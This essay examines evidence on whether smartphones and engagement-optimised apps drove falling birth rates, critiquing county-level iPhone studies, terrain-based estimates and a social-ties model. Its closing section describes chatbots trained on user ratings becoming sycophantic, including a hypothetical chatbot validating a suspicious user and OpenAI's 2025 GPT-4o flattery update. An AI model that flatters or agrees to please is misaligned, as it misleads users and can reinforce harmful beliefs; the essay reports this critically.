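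The general fertility rate in the United States (annual live births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) stayed between 65 and 70 from 1980 to 2007. By 2024 it had fallen to 54, a drop of 22 per cent. Myers and Hooper (2026) calculate in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* that birth rates fell by 70 per cent at ages 15 to 19, 47 per cent at ages 20 to 24 and 7 per cent at ages 30 to 34, but rose by 14 per cent at ages 35 to 39.

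Economists at first blamed the recession that began in December 2007 for the fall in births. Births usually fall in a recession and recover afterwards, but this time they kept falling through the long expansion of the 2010s.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, estimate that about half of the decline in birth rates between 2007 and 2023 came from women having children later. They stress that women born in 1990 had an average of only 1.62 children by age 33, compared with 2.16 for women born in 1975, but the figure for the older women includes all the children they had after that age. They estimate that the younger women would have about 0.38 more each at 2023 birth rates, which would bring their average to about 2.0, or 7 per cent fewer than the older women.

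Teenage births fell because there were fewer pregnancies. Pregnancies at ages 15 to 17 fell from 38 to 11 per 1,000 between 2007 and 2020, while the share ending in abortion stayed at about 30 per cent. Myers and Hooper also cite research showing that the overall decline was steepest for unintended births. If the six five-year age groups between 15 and 44 were equal in size, teenagers would account for nearly a third of the fall in the general fertility rate. Governments had spent years trying to reduce teenage pregnancy, for example through England's Teenage Pregnancy Strategy, so policymakers wanted a large part of the "baby bust".

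### The years when only AT&T had the iPhone

Apple launched the iPhone in June 2007, and until February 2011 Americans could use it only with a contract from the mobile carrier AT&T. People outside AT&T's mobile broadband network had little reason to buy one, so Myers and Hooper compared births in counties inside and outside that network.

The researchers used a map of AT&T coverage from December 2010. In 914 counties, more than 90 per cent of people lived in areas with coverage, and in 1,399 counties fewer than 10 per cent did. They excluded the 794 counties in between from the main comparison. Since pregnancy lasts about nine months, they treated 2008 as the first year in which the iPhone could have affected births.

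Between 2007 and 2011, teenage birth rates fell by 26.0 per cent in covered counties and 13.8 per cent in uncovered ones. The simplest difference-in-differences estimate is the gap between the two, 12.2 percentage points. But in the average covered county, 66 per cent of the population lived in urban areas, compared with 28 per cent in the average uncovered county. Median household income was also higher in covered counties, at $74,000 against $56,300. If teenage births would have fallen faster in cities anyway, the simple estimate would overstate the iPhone's effect.

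Myers and Hooper tried to solve this by giving some uncovered counties more weight than others, in two ways. The first, entropy balancing, chooses weights that make the uncovered counties resemble the covered ones in their urban, Black and Hispanic population shares and their Republican vote. Mostly urban counties without AT&T coverage are rare, so each gets a large weight. As a result, the 1,399 uncovered counties provide only as much statistical information as about 77 equally weighted ones.

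The second method, synthetic difference-in-differences, matches counties on earlier birth trends instead of these characteristics. If births in covered counties had been falling by 1 per cent a year before the iPhone, the comparison would be a weighted mix of uncovered counties in which births had also been falling by about 1 per cent a year. The method also gives some of the earlier years more weight than others.

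The estimated effects on birth rates, averaged over 2008 to 2011, were:

| Age | Matching characteristics | Matching earlier trends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (not significant) | −2.5% |

For the youngest women, the second method gives roughly twice the effect of the first. Myers and Hooper attribute the gap to how the methods handle the years before the iPhone, when births in covered counties had already begun to fall relative to the reweighted uncovered ones. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on an assumption about those years. Myers and Hooper prefer the larger estimates because the second method allows for the earlier decline. This is a little puzzling, since allowing for a decline already under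 way would normally make the later effect look smaller.

### Cities and the recession

In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, the demographer Dowd objects that AT&T built its network where it expected customers, not at random, so covered counties probably differed from others in many ways that the weights don't capture. She is particularly worried about the recession, because the housing crash hit cities hardest and AT&T's network covered the cities.

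Myers and Hooper adjusted for each county's unemployment, poverty, income and house prices in some of their models, and the estimated effects for young women remained. Michigan Public's *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?* (2026) reports that they also remain after controlling for population density. But these controls assume that people in different places respond to the same shock in the same way. Suppose unemployment rises by 3 points in both a city and a farming county. If couples in the city put off having a baby because they fear losing an expensive house, and couples in the farming county do not, adjusting for unemployment will leave a difference that looks like an effect of the iPhone.

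Myers and Hooper repeated their analysis without counties where T-Mobile had much coverage, because the first Android phone ran on its network. This also removed most of the urban covered counties, leaving 369 of the original 914. The effect for teenagers dropped from 8 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent, and the effect at ages 20 to 24 from 6.6 per cent to a little under 4. These effects are little more than half as large as the main ones, though Myers and Hooper call them similar. They may be smaller because rural women bought fewer iPhones. Part of the main estimate could also have come from cities for reasons unrelated to phones.

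### What happened on rival networks

If the method only detects that births were falling in better-connected counties, it should find the same pattern in counties served by other carriers. Myers and Hooper therefore looked at counties with coverage from Verizon or Sprint but not AT&T. Neither carrier sold the iPhone during these years, and neither sold Android phones until late 2009, so their coverage should have had no effect on births in 2008 and 2009.

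Myers and Hooper describe the results as null in their abstract, which is true for teenagers on both networks and for women aged 20 to 24 on Verizon's. But at ages 25 to 39, births fell by about 3 to 5 per cent in Verizon counties relative to counties without coverage, which is at least as large as the supposed effect of the iPhone at those ages. On Sprint's network, births at ages 20 to 24 fell by about 3 per cent, nearly half the main estimate for that group. Myers and Hooper acknowledge in an appendix that the results for older women need caution, and they rest their main claim on ages 15 to 24.

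The Sprint counties also provide some evidence that smartphones lowered birth rates. By 2011, when births could fully reflect the arrival of Android phones, teenage births there had fallen by about 8 per cent relative to places without coverage. In Verizon counties the fall was about 3 per cent and not statistically significant, and there was no fall at ages 20 to 24.

The paper also tests its methods by using false arrival dates for the iPhone, in each year from 2003 to 2006, to see whether they still show an effect. The second method mostly passes this test for young women. The first does badly. In five of the six age groups, its largest false effect is bigger than its estimate for the iPhone's real first year. Dowd adds that even a perfect result would be only partly reassuring, because all the false dates come before the recession. A method could pass the test in those years and still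 attribute effects of the recession to the iPhone in 2008.

She suggests testing whether AT&T coverage also predicts things that an iPhone shouldn't affect, such as house repossessions or drug overdoses. If it does, the method is probably picking up something else about covered counties. In a reply to her post, one of the paper's authors said they were preparing a revision with new checks. These include comparing places of similar population density in each year, using a longer period before the iPhone, and estimating the effect separately for more and less urban counties. The author called the results reassuring but gave no figures. In late August 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research still listed Myers and Hooper's original abstract, and no independent team seems to have replicated the study.

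### From county estimates to half the national decline

Myers and Hooper's main claim is that the iPhone explains 33 to 52 per cent of the fall in the general fertility rate between 2007 and 2011. They reach this national figure by estimating how many babies each county would have had without the iPhone.

They first scale the effect to each county's coverage. The covered and uncovered counties differed in coverage by about 98 percentage points, so a county with 49 per cent coverage gets half the estimated effect. Half of the larger estimate for women aged 20 to 24 in 2011 is a reduction of about 5 per cent. Such a county with 1,000 recorded births to women of that age would have had about 1,055 without the iPhone.

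Adding up all the counties gives a national birth rate for each age group. The teenage rate fell from 41.5 births per 1,000 in 2007 to 31.2 in 2011. On the larger estimate, it would have fallen only to 34.4 without the iPhone, so the iPhone accounts for 3.2 of the 10.3-point fall, or 31 per cent. Across all ages, the general fertility rate fell by 6.2 births per 1,000 women, of which the iPhone accounts for 2.1 by one method and 3.2 by the other.

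The percentages are high partly because the total fall in those four years was only about 9 per cent. By 2024 the rate had fallen by about 15 births, and 2.1 to 3.2 births would be 14 to 21 per cent of that. The effect may have grown as more people bought smartphones, but the study doesn't measure this. Dowd points out that the abstract gives the 22 per cent fall since 2007 and then the share explained by the iPhone, but omits that the share covers a much shorter period.

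The range of 33 to 52 per cent also understates the uncertainty, because its ends are the best estimates from two methods, each with its own margin of error. The calculation also includes women aged 30 to 44, for whom the tests on rival networks failed. It implies that their birth rate in 2011 would have been 52.2 or 52.6 per 1,000 without the iPhone, instead of 50.8. If they make up half of all women aged 15 to 44, they contribute 0.7 to 0.9 births per 1,000 women to the overall decline attributed to the iPhone. Leaving them out would reduce the range to roughly 23 to 37 per cent.

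The results are also hard to apply to the whole country, because only about 9 per cent of American women aged 15 to 44 lived in the uncovered counties. An estimate for a mostly urban population therefore depends on a comparison with places where few people live, and especially on the few of those places that resemble cities.

### Could so few iPhones prevent so many births?

In May 2011, about 12 per cent of American women and 13 per cent of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone. Myers and Hooper put the figures at 14 and 15 per cent in places with AT&T coverage. If women and men there paired up at random, at least one partner would have an iPhone in about 27 per cent of couples (1 − 0.86 × 0.85).

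The larger estimate implies that by 2011 births at this age were 10.1 per cent lower in covered counties. If only couples with an iPhone were affected, their births must have fallen by about 37 per cent (10.1 ÷ 0.27). The smaller estimate implies a fall of about 14 per cent. For teenagers, the same calculation gives 40 to 56 per cent, which seems implausibly large.

Myers and Hooper regard this calculation as only a rough check, because a phone can affect people who don't own one. If three people in a group of friends stay at home with their phones, the others may not hold a party at which two guests would have met. This could reduce births among people without iPhones and make the effect per owner much smaller. But when only about one young person in eight had an iPhone, most groups of friends would have included few owners.

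The timing makes this harder to believe. When Myers and Hooper looked only at births in 2008 and 2009, they still found falls of about 6 per cent among teenagers and 4 per cent among women aged 20 to 24. Nearly all of those babies were conceived before spring 2009. The first iPhone cost $499, required a two-year contract at about $60 a month, and had no App Store until July 2008. Instagram did not launch until October 2010. Dowd accepts that smartphones may have changed relationships later, but doubts that these early phones could have done it so quickly.

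ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) summarises the proposed mechanism as phones filling time in which people would otherwise form relationships. That should affect people without a partner most, but Myers and Hooper found nearly the same fall for married women (3.9 per cent) as for unmarried women (4.3 per cent), and for first births as for later ones. They found no effect among Black women, for whom the estimated 1 per cent rise could easily be due to chance. They suggest that Black women may have been more likely to choose Android phones, or that their birth rates were following a different trend before 2007, but they don't test either explanation.

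Surveys give conflicting evidence on whether teenagers started having less sex. In the national survey that Myers and Hooper trust most, the share of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month was 24 per cent in 2002 and 25 per cent in 2017–2019. Among those who answered about the last time they had sex, the share who had used contraception rose from 84 to 94 per cent. In a school survey that Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use, the share of pupils who had ever had sex fell from 48 to 38 per cent between 2007 and 2019. Myers and Hooper distrust the school survey because it doesn't define sex and many schools have stopped taking part. If they are right, better contraception probably explains more of the fall in teenage births than lost time with friends does. Phones might still have contributed by making information about contraception easier to find.

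In remarks quoted in Axios' *The iPhone lowered the birth rate, new paper finds* (2026), Phillip Levine, an economist at Wellesley College who studies fertility, called the iPhone an example of the social influences behind the decline. This looser claim is easier to defend than any particular percentage.

### Teenage births in 128 countries

A cause that operated only in America can't explain a fall in births elsewhere. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo looked at teenage birth rates in 128 countries. They dated the arrival of smartphones in each country to the year the iPhone went on sale or the year the country reached 80 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, whichever came later.

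In 19 high-income countries, the median teenage birth rate was falling by about 2 per cent a year before that date and by nearly 7 per cent a year a few years after it. In the full sample, the decline sped up from about 1 to 3 per cent a year. This is evidence against explanations specific to one country, such as changes to American health insurance. Australia avoided the recession and still had a sharp break in trend, which counts against the recession as the only cause.

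However, the smartphone date in the high-income countries was almost always 2007 or 2008, so the comparison can't separate the effect of phones from that of anything else that changed across those countries at the time. Smartphones were also still rare then. The economists themselves say that ownership did not reach half of Americans until about 2012, and that much of Western Europe took a year or two longer.

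They answer with a model in which teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. Let *m* be the share of friends who socialise by phone and *p* the price of a phone. In the version they plot, a teenager with average tastes gets a benefit of 1 − *m* from meeting people in person and 1.5 + 2*m* − *p* from using a phone. When *p* is 2, the phone is better only if more than half of their friends use one. When *p* falls to 0.5, the phone is at least as good even if none of their friends use one. A steady fall in price can therefore change little for years and then move a whole group of friends onto their phones at once. A teenager who then gives up their phone alone will mostly miss out, as in the collective trap that American students described for TikTok.

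Hudson and Moscoso Boedo put the tipping point at 2006 or 2007, when more than half of American teenagers had a mobile phone, though most of those phones were not smartphones. If they are right about the date, texting on ordinary phones may have started the change, and the iPhone would be a marker for a broader shift, as they acknowledge.

The paper also reports that the break was specific to the young. The economists subtracted the change in the country's overall birth rate from each age group's change, and found a clear fall for teenagers and nothing for women over 25. In rich countries, the result for women over 25 is close to automatic, because most babies there are born to women of that age and subtracting the overall change removes most of any change in that group. The method can show that teenage births fell faster than others, but not whether smartphones affected older women.

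It is also difficult to say how sharply the trend changed. American teenage births were already falling before 2007, probably largely because of contraception and later first sex. The birth rate fell 5.6 times as fast per year in 2007–2020 as in 1998–2007. Over a longer period, the annual fall in pregnancies at ages 15 to 17 only doubled, from 4.9 per cent in 1991–2006 to 9.8 per cent afterwards. The first change looks larger partly because the comparison starts later and includes a few years just before 2007 when the decline had stalled.

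### Using mountains to estimate the effect of coverage

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used rugged terrain as an instrumental variable to get a causal estimate within the United States. Cables and phone masts cost more to install in mountains, so rugged counties tend to have worse coverage for reasons unrelated to teenagers.

Across 3,084 counties, they estimate that an extra 10 percentage points of 4G coverage made the fall in teenage births between 2003 and 2018 about 9.8 points larger, and that an extra 10 points of fixed broadband made it about 18.9 points larger. The link between terrain and coverage is strong, unlike the link in use between neighbouring counties in the study of dating apps and marriage.

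The weaker assumption is that mountains affect teenage births only through the internet. Rugged counties are also poorer, and adding income to the model shrinks the estimated effect of 4G by about 65 per cent. The economists leave income out because faster internet may raise incomes, and adjusting for income would then remove part of the effect they want to measure. That is reasonable, but mountains were making counties poorer long before the internet arrived. The economists also adjust for each county's teenage birth rate in 2003, which accounts for different starting points but not for every reason poor and rich counties later diverged.

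The estimates are also very large. Taken literally, they imply that going from no 4G coverage to full coverage would cut teenage births by about 62 per cent (1 − *e*^−0.98). The American teenage birth rate fell by 60 per cent between 2003 and 2019, so 4G would explain the whole decline, with no role for contraception, the recession or earlier phones. But the decline began to speed up about three years before the first commercial 4G network in the United States opened in December 2010. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo warn that the result may apply mainly to rural counties where terrain made a big difference to coverage, and that the average effect could be smaller.

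Their second method suggests that the effect is much smaller. It follows the same counties over time to test whether teenage births fell after coverage improved. An extra 10 points of 4G coverage lowered births by only 0.07 per cent over four years, about 1/140 of the estimate from terrain. When they allowed counties of different population density to follow different trends, even that effect disappeared. They reply that 4G reached cities before rural areas, so this adjustment removes most of the variation they need. That may be true, but then the test can't distinguish the effect of 4G from that of other changes in cities.

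The broadband result is more reliable. A 10-percentage-point increase in broadband lowered teenage births by 0.83 per cent over four years, or 0.59 per cent after adjusting for trends by density and race. The larger figure implies that the whole rise in broadband over the period lowered teenage births by about 4.6 per cent. This seems much more plausible than the terrain estimate, but teenage births fell by around 70 per cent, so broadband would be a minor cause.

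The economists say the two methods measure different things, since one compares places over 15 years and the other follows changes within a place over four years. Slow effects could well be larger, but only an unusual process would make them 140 times as large.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also used the terrain method to study teenage suicide, which they expected to rise with coverage if phones isolate teenagers. An extra 10 points of 4G coverage appeared to add between 2.7 and 4.0 deaths per 100,000 teenagers, compared with an average rate of 13.9. The method assumes a straight-line relationship, so removing 60 points of coverage would prevent at least 16 deaths per 100,000, which is more than the average rate. They see the suicide result as support for their theory, but because the method implies something impossible about suicide, its very large estimates for births deserve less trust.

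Finally, they repeated the study over time in 294 local authorities in England. Pregnancies among under-18s fell by 69 per cent between 2007 and 2020, and an extra 10 percentage points of 4G coverage was associated with about 5.7 per cent fewer of these pregnancies over four years. The effect appeared in the first year, vanished for two years and then returned. The economists had no coverage figures for the years between 2013 and 2017 and assumed that coverage changed at a steady rate, so they may have matched some changes to the wrong years. Britain got 4G even later than America, after the decline had already been rapid for about five years.

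### Shallow and deep ties

*Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026), a second paper by the two economists, extends the argument from teenagers to everyone. It divides social life into shallow connections, which phones make almost effortless, and deep ones, which need time together in person. In the model, relationships deepen when people spend time together and weaken when they stop. People with shallower relationships are less likely to form a couple and have children, and the couples who do form are more likely to separate.

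They set the model's five parameters to match American data on time use and births from 2007 to 2024, so it is not surprising that the model reproduces nearly all of the fall in the number of children per adult. In a harder test, they kept the American parameters but used each country's own wages and prices. The model then matches the fall in the median member of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, to within one percentage point, though matching the median is much easier than matching each country.

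To estimate the contribution of phones, the researchers ran the model again with the price of phones, relative to other goods, fixed at its 2007 level. They report that this explains 43 per cent of the decline. In the introduction, they write that the rerun "produces" 43 per cent, which could mean that this much of the fall would have happened anyway and that phones caused the other 57 per cent, but the rest of the discussion treats 43 per cent as the share due to phones. On either reading, the figure holds only if the model is right. It isn't separate evidence that cheaper phones caused people to have fewer children, because the model assumes this.

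The figure resembles Myers and Hooper's 33 to 52 per cent, but the two shouldn't be treated as confirming each other. One comes from differences between counties over four years, and the other from a model of the whole economy over 17 years.

The paper also directly estimates the effect on marriage, again using terrain. It compares women in counties with different terrain who were born in different years between 1985 and 1995, and so had different amounts of 4G coverage between the ages of 18 and 25. Full coverage at those ages appears to lower the share of women who have ever married by 34 percentage points.

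An effect of 34 points is hard to believe. 4G went from nowhere to almost everywhere within a few years, so an effect that large should have produced a much bigger fall in marriage than anyone has observed. The share of American 40-year-olds who had never married rose by 19 points, from 6 per cent in 1980 to 25 per cent in 2021, and the share of all adults aged 25 to 44 who were married fell by 10 points between 2003 and 2024. Some of the estimated effect could be delay, because the youngest of the women studied were still in their twenties for most of the period and may marry later. But it seems more likely that young women in mountainous counties were already marrying on a different schedule, and that some of the estimated effect reflects this difference rather than 4G.

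There is also some doubt about whether having fewer couples explains lower birth rates everywhere. According to the paper, 70 per cent of the fall in children per adult in the United States came from fewer people being married. Research it cites on Finland found that about 75 per cent of the fall in first births since 2010 came instead from people who already had a partner. The model allows for both results because weak ties can also put couples off having children, but this means it can fit almost any pattern.

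### Earlier studies of broadband

Economists studied the internet's effect on births before they studied the iPhone's, and their results were mixed. Guldi and Herbst (2017) estimated that the spread of broadband explained at least 7 per cent of the fall in American teenage births between 1999 and 2007. This is a modest share, and nearly all of that period came before the iPhone was released.

Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2019) found that broadband in Germany raised births among highly educated women aged 25 to 45, perhaps partly because it let them work from home or part time and so combine a job with a child more easily. They found no such increase among less educated women.

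These results are compatible because they concern different women and probably different kinds of pregnancy. A 16-year-old who learns online where to get contraception may avoid having a baby she didn't want, while a 35-year-old who can work from home may have a baby she wanted. In both cases the internet would have brought people closer to the number of children they wanted, even though it lowered births in one group and raised them in the other. If phones instead stop people from finding a partner they would have liked to have children with, those people may have fewer children than they wanted. We can't tell from the birth rate alone which has happened. Researchers could find out more by asking people in their early twenties how many children they want, then asking 20 years later how many they had and, if they had fewer, why.

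## How much of these changes can be traced to optimisation

Anyone who attributes the fall in couples and births to engagement optimisation has to show that there would have been more of both if people had had the same phones and apps but companies had not tuned the apps to increase use.

Two of the four links in that claim are fairly well supported: companies changed designs to raise engagement, and ranked feeds raised use. The evidence that this extra use displaced time with other people is weaker, because it comes from people who quit a platform entirely. To judge whether the effect is large enough to explain the trends, we need to know which products existed in the years each study covers.

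### Which products existed when births fell

A product can affect births only about nine months after people start using it.

| Product or change | Date | First births it could affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's News Feed | September 2006 | 2007 |
| iPhone, with no App Store | June 2007 | 2008 |
| App Store, with 500 apps | July 2008 | 2009 |
| Push notifications from iPhone apps | 2009 | Late 2009 or 2010 |
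| Instagram | October 2010 | Mid-2011 |
| YouTube's switch to watch time | 2012 | Late 2012 or 2013 |
| Tinder | 2012 | 2013 |
| Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" | January 2018 | Late 2018 |

Most of the dates for phones and apps come from *The iPhone Was Not Yet the Ecosystem* (2026), an anonymous draft comment on the iPhone study. Dowd gives the same dates for the iPhone, the App Store and Instagram.

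Myers and Hooper studied births up to 2011, so their results could include almost no effect from Instagram and none from Tinder. TikTok did not reach American users until the late 2010s. Dowd recalls that the first iPhone's connection was too slow to stream video, and that the top apps after the App Store opened included "Koi Pond" and "Texas Hold 'em".

The optimisation of Facebook's feed is harder to date relative to the spread of smartphones, because the company refined its ranking gradually, with no single date when the feed became heavily optimised. The News Feed was nine months old when the iPhone went on sale, and by 2010 Facebook's app was among the most popular on iPhones, Android phones and BlackBerrys. But the ranking formula that angered publishers and political parties came seven years after AT&T's monopoly on the iPhone ended.

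Myers and Hooper suggest that social media apps engineered to hold attention replaced time with friends. This explanation fits later phones better than the ones in their study. If the iPhone did lower births between 2008 and 2011, most of the effect probably came from having a phone with mobile internet. Optimisation may have contributed a little, since the first iPhone came with YouTube, which already recommended videos to increase views.

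Studies of later years cover a period when heavily optimised apps were in use, but they can't isolate the effects of those apps. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo follow American counties to 2018 and beyond, by which time most of the products in the table were in wide use. But a county that gets 4G gets everything that runs on it, including maps, text messages and video calls.

### What else a phone brings

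Even the social effects of a phone could come from several sources, and some of them involve little or no optimisation. A text from a friend arrives without any software deciding whether it will raise engagement. Each channel should leave different traces:

| Channel | What we should see if it lowered births |
| --- | --- |
| Messaging | Births fall where people text a lot, even on ordinary phones |
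| Social media feeds | People who already have phones see friends less after a feed arrives or its ranking changes |
| Games | Time with others falls most among people who take up gaming |
| Pornography | People have less sex with partners, even if they see friends as often as before |
| Information on contraception | Contraceptive use rises and pregnancies fall, but people have as much sex as before |
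| Dating apps | No effect before 2013, then changes in how many couples form or how long they take |

Text messaging is the most serious alternative explanation for the changes in the early years. The anonymous comment cites Pew Research Center surveys, which found that 54 per cent of American teenagers texted daily in September 2009, up from 38 per cent in February 2008. A third of those who texted sent more than 100 texts a day. In 2011, 77 per cent of teenagers had a mobile phone, but only 23 per cent had a smartphone.

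The comment also proposes using the iPod touch as a test. Apple released it in September 2007 with a web browser, YouTube and an interface much like the iPhone's, and later added the App Store, but it needed only Wi-Fi. If apps lowered births, places where many young people had an iPod touch should show some of the effect even without AT&T coverage. If births fell only where the iPhone worked, the cause was probably being connected everywhere, or else something about those places.

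Games usually get too little attention in this debate. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo) cites research showing that young men spent 99 more hours a year on gaming and recreational computing in 2012–2015 than in 2004–2007, or about 16 more minutes a day. Many game companies also run A/B tests, so some of this time could be due to optimisation, but people can also spend hours on a good game that wasn't optimised this way.

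National surveys suggest that different channels may matter at different ages. The teenage figures that Myers and Hooper trust most are consistent with the contraception channel. Among women in their twenties, the share who had had sex in the past month fell between 2002 and 2017–2019, from 59 to 54 per cent at ages 20 to 24 and from 75 to 61 per cent at ages 25 to 29. Pornography, games or less time with other people could explain this decline, but so could people having fewer partners for some other reason. Myers and Hooper could not link these surveys to phone coverage.

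American searches for "porn" reportedly more than doubled relative to other Google searches between 2007 and 2011. But people could already watch pornography on computers, and national search data can't show whether iPhones caused the rise.

### Multiplying the links

To estimate the effect of optimisation on births, we would have to multiply three quantities:

change in births = extra minutes of use caused by optimisation × in-person minutes lost per minute of use × change in births per in-person minute lost

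The first has a partial estimate from the 2020 trials, in which chronological feeds cut use by 10 to 20 per cent. For someone who spends two hours a day on such apps, that would be 12 to 24 minutes. This estimate may be too low, because it leaves out notifications, autoplay and hundreds of small launches, or too high, because some of that time went to other apps. None of the studies described so far estimates the extra use from everything companies optimise.

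There is no good causal estimate of how much digital leisure displaces in-person socialising. In American time diaries, people aged 15 to 24 spent 53 minutes a day socialising in person in 2003 and 35 in 2024, while their time on games and computer leisure rose from 36 minutes to 67. If the rise in digital leisure caused the entire fall in socialising, each extra minute displaced 0.58 minutes of socialising. The same calculation for teenagers alone, from 2003 to 2019, gives 0.41 minutes. But these are two trends over the same years, and either could have had other causes.

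Myers and Hooper tried to measure this link more directly by matching time diaries to AT&T coverage. They estimated that full coverage lowered teenagers' time with friends by 20.5 per cent, but the p-value was 0.23, so this could easily be chance. Each person kept a diary for only one day, and most people don't see a friend on any given day. Even a more precise estimate would only show the effect of having coverage, not the effect of each minute of use.

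The third quantity has no direct estimate either. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model of teenage births assumes that conceptions are proportional to time spent with peers in person. This may be roughly right for teenagers who meet at parties, but it seems wrong for a couple who live together and see their friends less.

This illustration starts from 53 minutes of socialising a day for people aged 15 to 24. The high case uses the proportional assumption, and the low case assumes a fifth of that effect. I chose the low values to show the range and did not base them on a study.

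| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra use caused by optimisation | 10 minutes a day | 30 minutes a day |
| In-person minutes lost per minute of use | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| In-person time lost | 1 minute a day | 15 minutes a day |
| Fall in births per in-person minute lost | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| **Fall in births** | **0.4%** | **28%** |

Birth rates at ages 20 to 24 fell by 47 per cent between 2007 and 2024. Optimisation would explain less than a hundredth of that fall in the low case and more than half in the high case. These results differ by a factor of 75, although no single input differs by more than a factor of five.

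The high case is hard to believe. It attributes 15 of the 18 lost minutes of socialising to optimisation, which leaves only three for texting and everything else that changed in 20 years. It also needs lost socialising to reduce births one for one, yet the share of women aged 20 to 24 who had had sex in the past month fell by only about 8 per cent in relative terms, while socialising among young people fell by about a third. If births responded only a quarter as strongly, the high case would give a fall of about 7 per cent. (The survey question doesn't measure how often people had sex, so a quarter could be too low.)

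The evidence linking optimisation to fewer couples has the same gaps. None of these studies measured how many fewer relationships form for each hour less that people spend together.

### Why switching it off might not reverse it

The calculation also assumes that each person's minutes are independent of other people's, when people may go wherever their friends are. In Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model of teenagers, for example, with the values they plot, most of a group of friends moves onto phones once the price of a phone falls below about 1.46 (in arbitrary units). The friends go back to meeting in person only if the price rises above about 2.54.

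Suppose the price is 1.6 and the friends still meet in person. Companies then use A/B tests to make their apps more appealing, which has the same effect as cutting the price by 0.2. The effective price falls to 1.4, and the friends move onto their phones. If the companies later undo all those changes, the effective price returns to 1.6, but the friends stay on their phones because it would have to reach 2.54 to bring them back. Optimisation caused the move, but removing it afterwards in an experiment would have almost no effect.

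The model is only a theory, and real groups of friends may go back more easily than it predicts. But it's a good reason not to assume that a trial that switches off optimisation today measures what optimisation did over the past 15 years. The experiment on X found a similar asymmetry, though there it happened because people kept following the accounts that the ranking had shown them.

### Would an unoptimised phone have done the same?

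The best argument that optimisation mattered comes from the years after smartphones became common. If people who already own a phone use it more each year, getting a phone can't explain the increase, so something about what is on it must be improving. Companies were running thousands of tests to make such improvements. Teenage births in the typical rich country were also still falling by 6 to 8 per cent a year in the mid-2010s.

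However, phones improved in other ways at the same time. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite an index in which the quality-adjusted price of a smartphone fell by about 17 per cent a year from 2010 to 2018. Faster networks made video practical, and more friends came online. Births could also have kept falling even if use had stopped rising, as teenagers who had grown up with phones replaced those who hadn't.

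The best argument against tracing these changes to optimisation is that people took up unoptimised technology just as eagerly. Many teenagers sent 100 texts a day on phones with no feed, and most American teenagers already had a mobile phone when births started falling faster. If people mainly want to be in touch with their friends all day, a phone with only messages, a browser and a few games might have taken about as much time away from other activities. This argument is persuasive about the start of the decline in births, but less so about the hours people now spend watching strangers' videos, which texting can't easily explain.

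Hudson and Moscoso Boedo found that, after smartphones arrived, the annual decline in teenage births sped up by 4.7 percentage points in the 19 high-income countries, but by only 1.2 points in 33 countries where mobile subscriptions became common after the iPhone went on sale. This is rough evidence that optimised apps were not the main cause. If they had been, births should have fallen especially fast in the second group, where phones became common after the apps had matured.

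This is weak evidence against optimisation as a cause, because most of the later countries were poor, many of the subscriptions there were probably for ordinary phones, and more of the teenage mothers may have been married and wanted a child.

### A study that could decide

A deciding study would have to vary the optimisation and leave the phone alone. Researchers could randomly assign whole universities to one of three conditions before new students arrive and settle into groups of friends:

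- Students use the usual apps.
- Students use the same apps in a version that nobody tuned for engagement.
- Students have phones with calls, messages and maps, but no social media, video or dating apps.

If optimisation causes most of the harm, students in the second condition should see each other and form relationships about as often as those in the third. If the apps would displace just as much time without optimisation, students in the second condition should resemble those in the first. If all three groups look alike, either messaging causes the harm or phones cause little harm.

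The second condition is the hard one to create. A chronological feed would remove the ranking but keep the effects of hundreds of other launches. The companies would have to supply an old version of each app, or one that includes only changes chosen by a different measure, such as whether users said the app was worth their time. They would all have to take part at once, because students given a less engaging version of Instagram could otherwise switch to TikTok. Researchers would also need to record total use across every device, and time with other people, to measure the first two links separately.

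About 47 per cent of students in the Tinder study were in a relationship. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 4,400 people per condition to detect a difference of 3 percentage points in that share. If they survey 1,000 students at each university and 1 per cent of the variation lies between universities, they would need 11 times as many people, or about 49 universities per condition. Such an experiment would be expensive but possible.

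An effect on births would be much harder to detect. If 20 per cent of participants would normally have a child within the follow-up period, researchers would need about 280 groups of 1,000 people in each condition to detect a fall to 19 per cent, and would have to keep the groups on different apps for years. It would be more practical for platforms to release the dates on which they launched major ranking changes in different countries. Researchers could then check whether births changed about a year later in the places that got each change first, provided that the companies had not chosen those places for reasons connected with births.

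## The same testing method in AI chatbots

An AI chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, which is software trained on a huge amount of text to reply to what people type. Companies test these models much as they test feeds, and are more likely to launch a new version if users rate its answers highly and come back more often.

Users' reactions can also shape a chatbot earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning, engineers have the model write answers, then score those answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from reward signals, which can include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

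A ranking system can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot produces the content itself. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbour is spying on him. A feed optimised for engagement might show him videos about surveillance. A chatbot trained to please him could agree that his neighbour sounds suspicious, ask what else he has noticed, and use his answer in its next reply. He may also come to think of the chatbot as a friend, which is unlikely with a ranking system.

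### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, involving fresher data, ChatGPT's memory of users and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with people.

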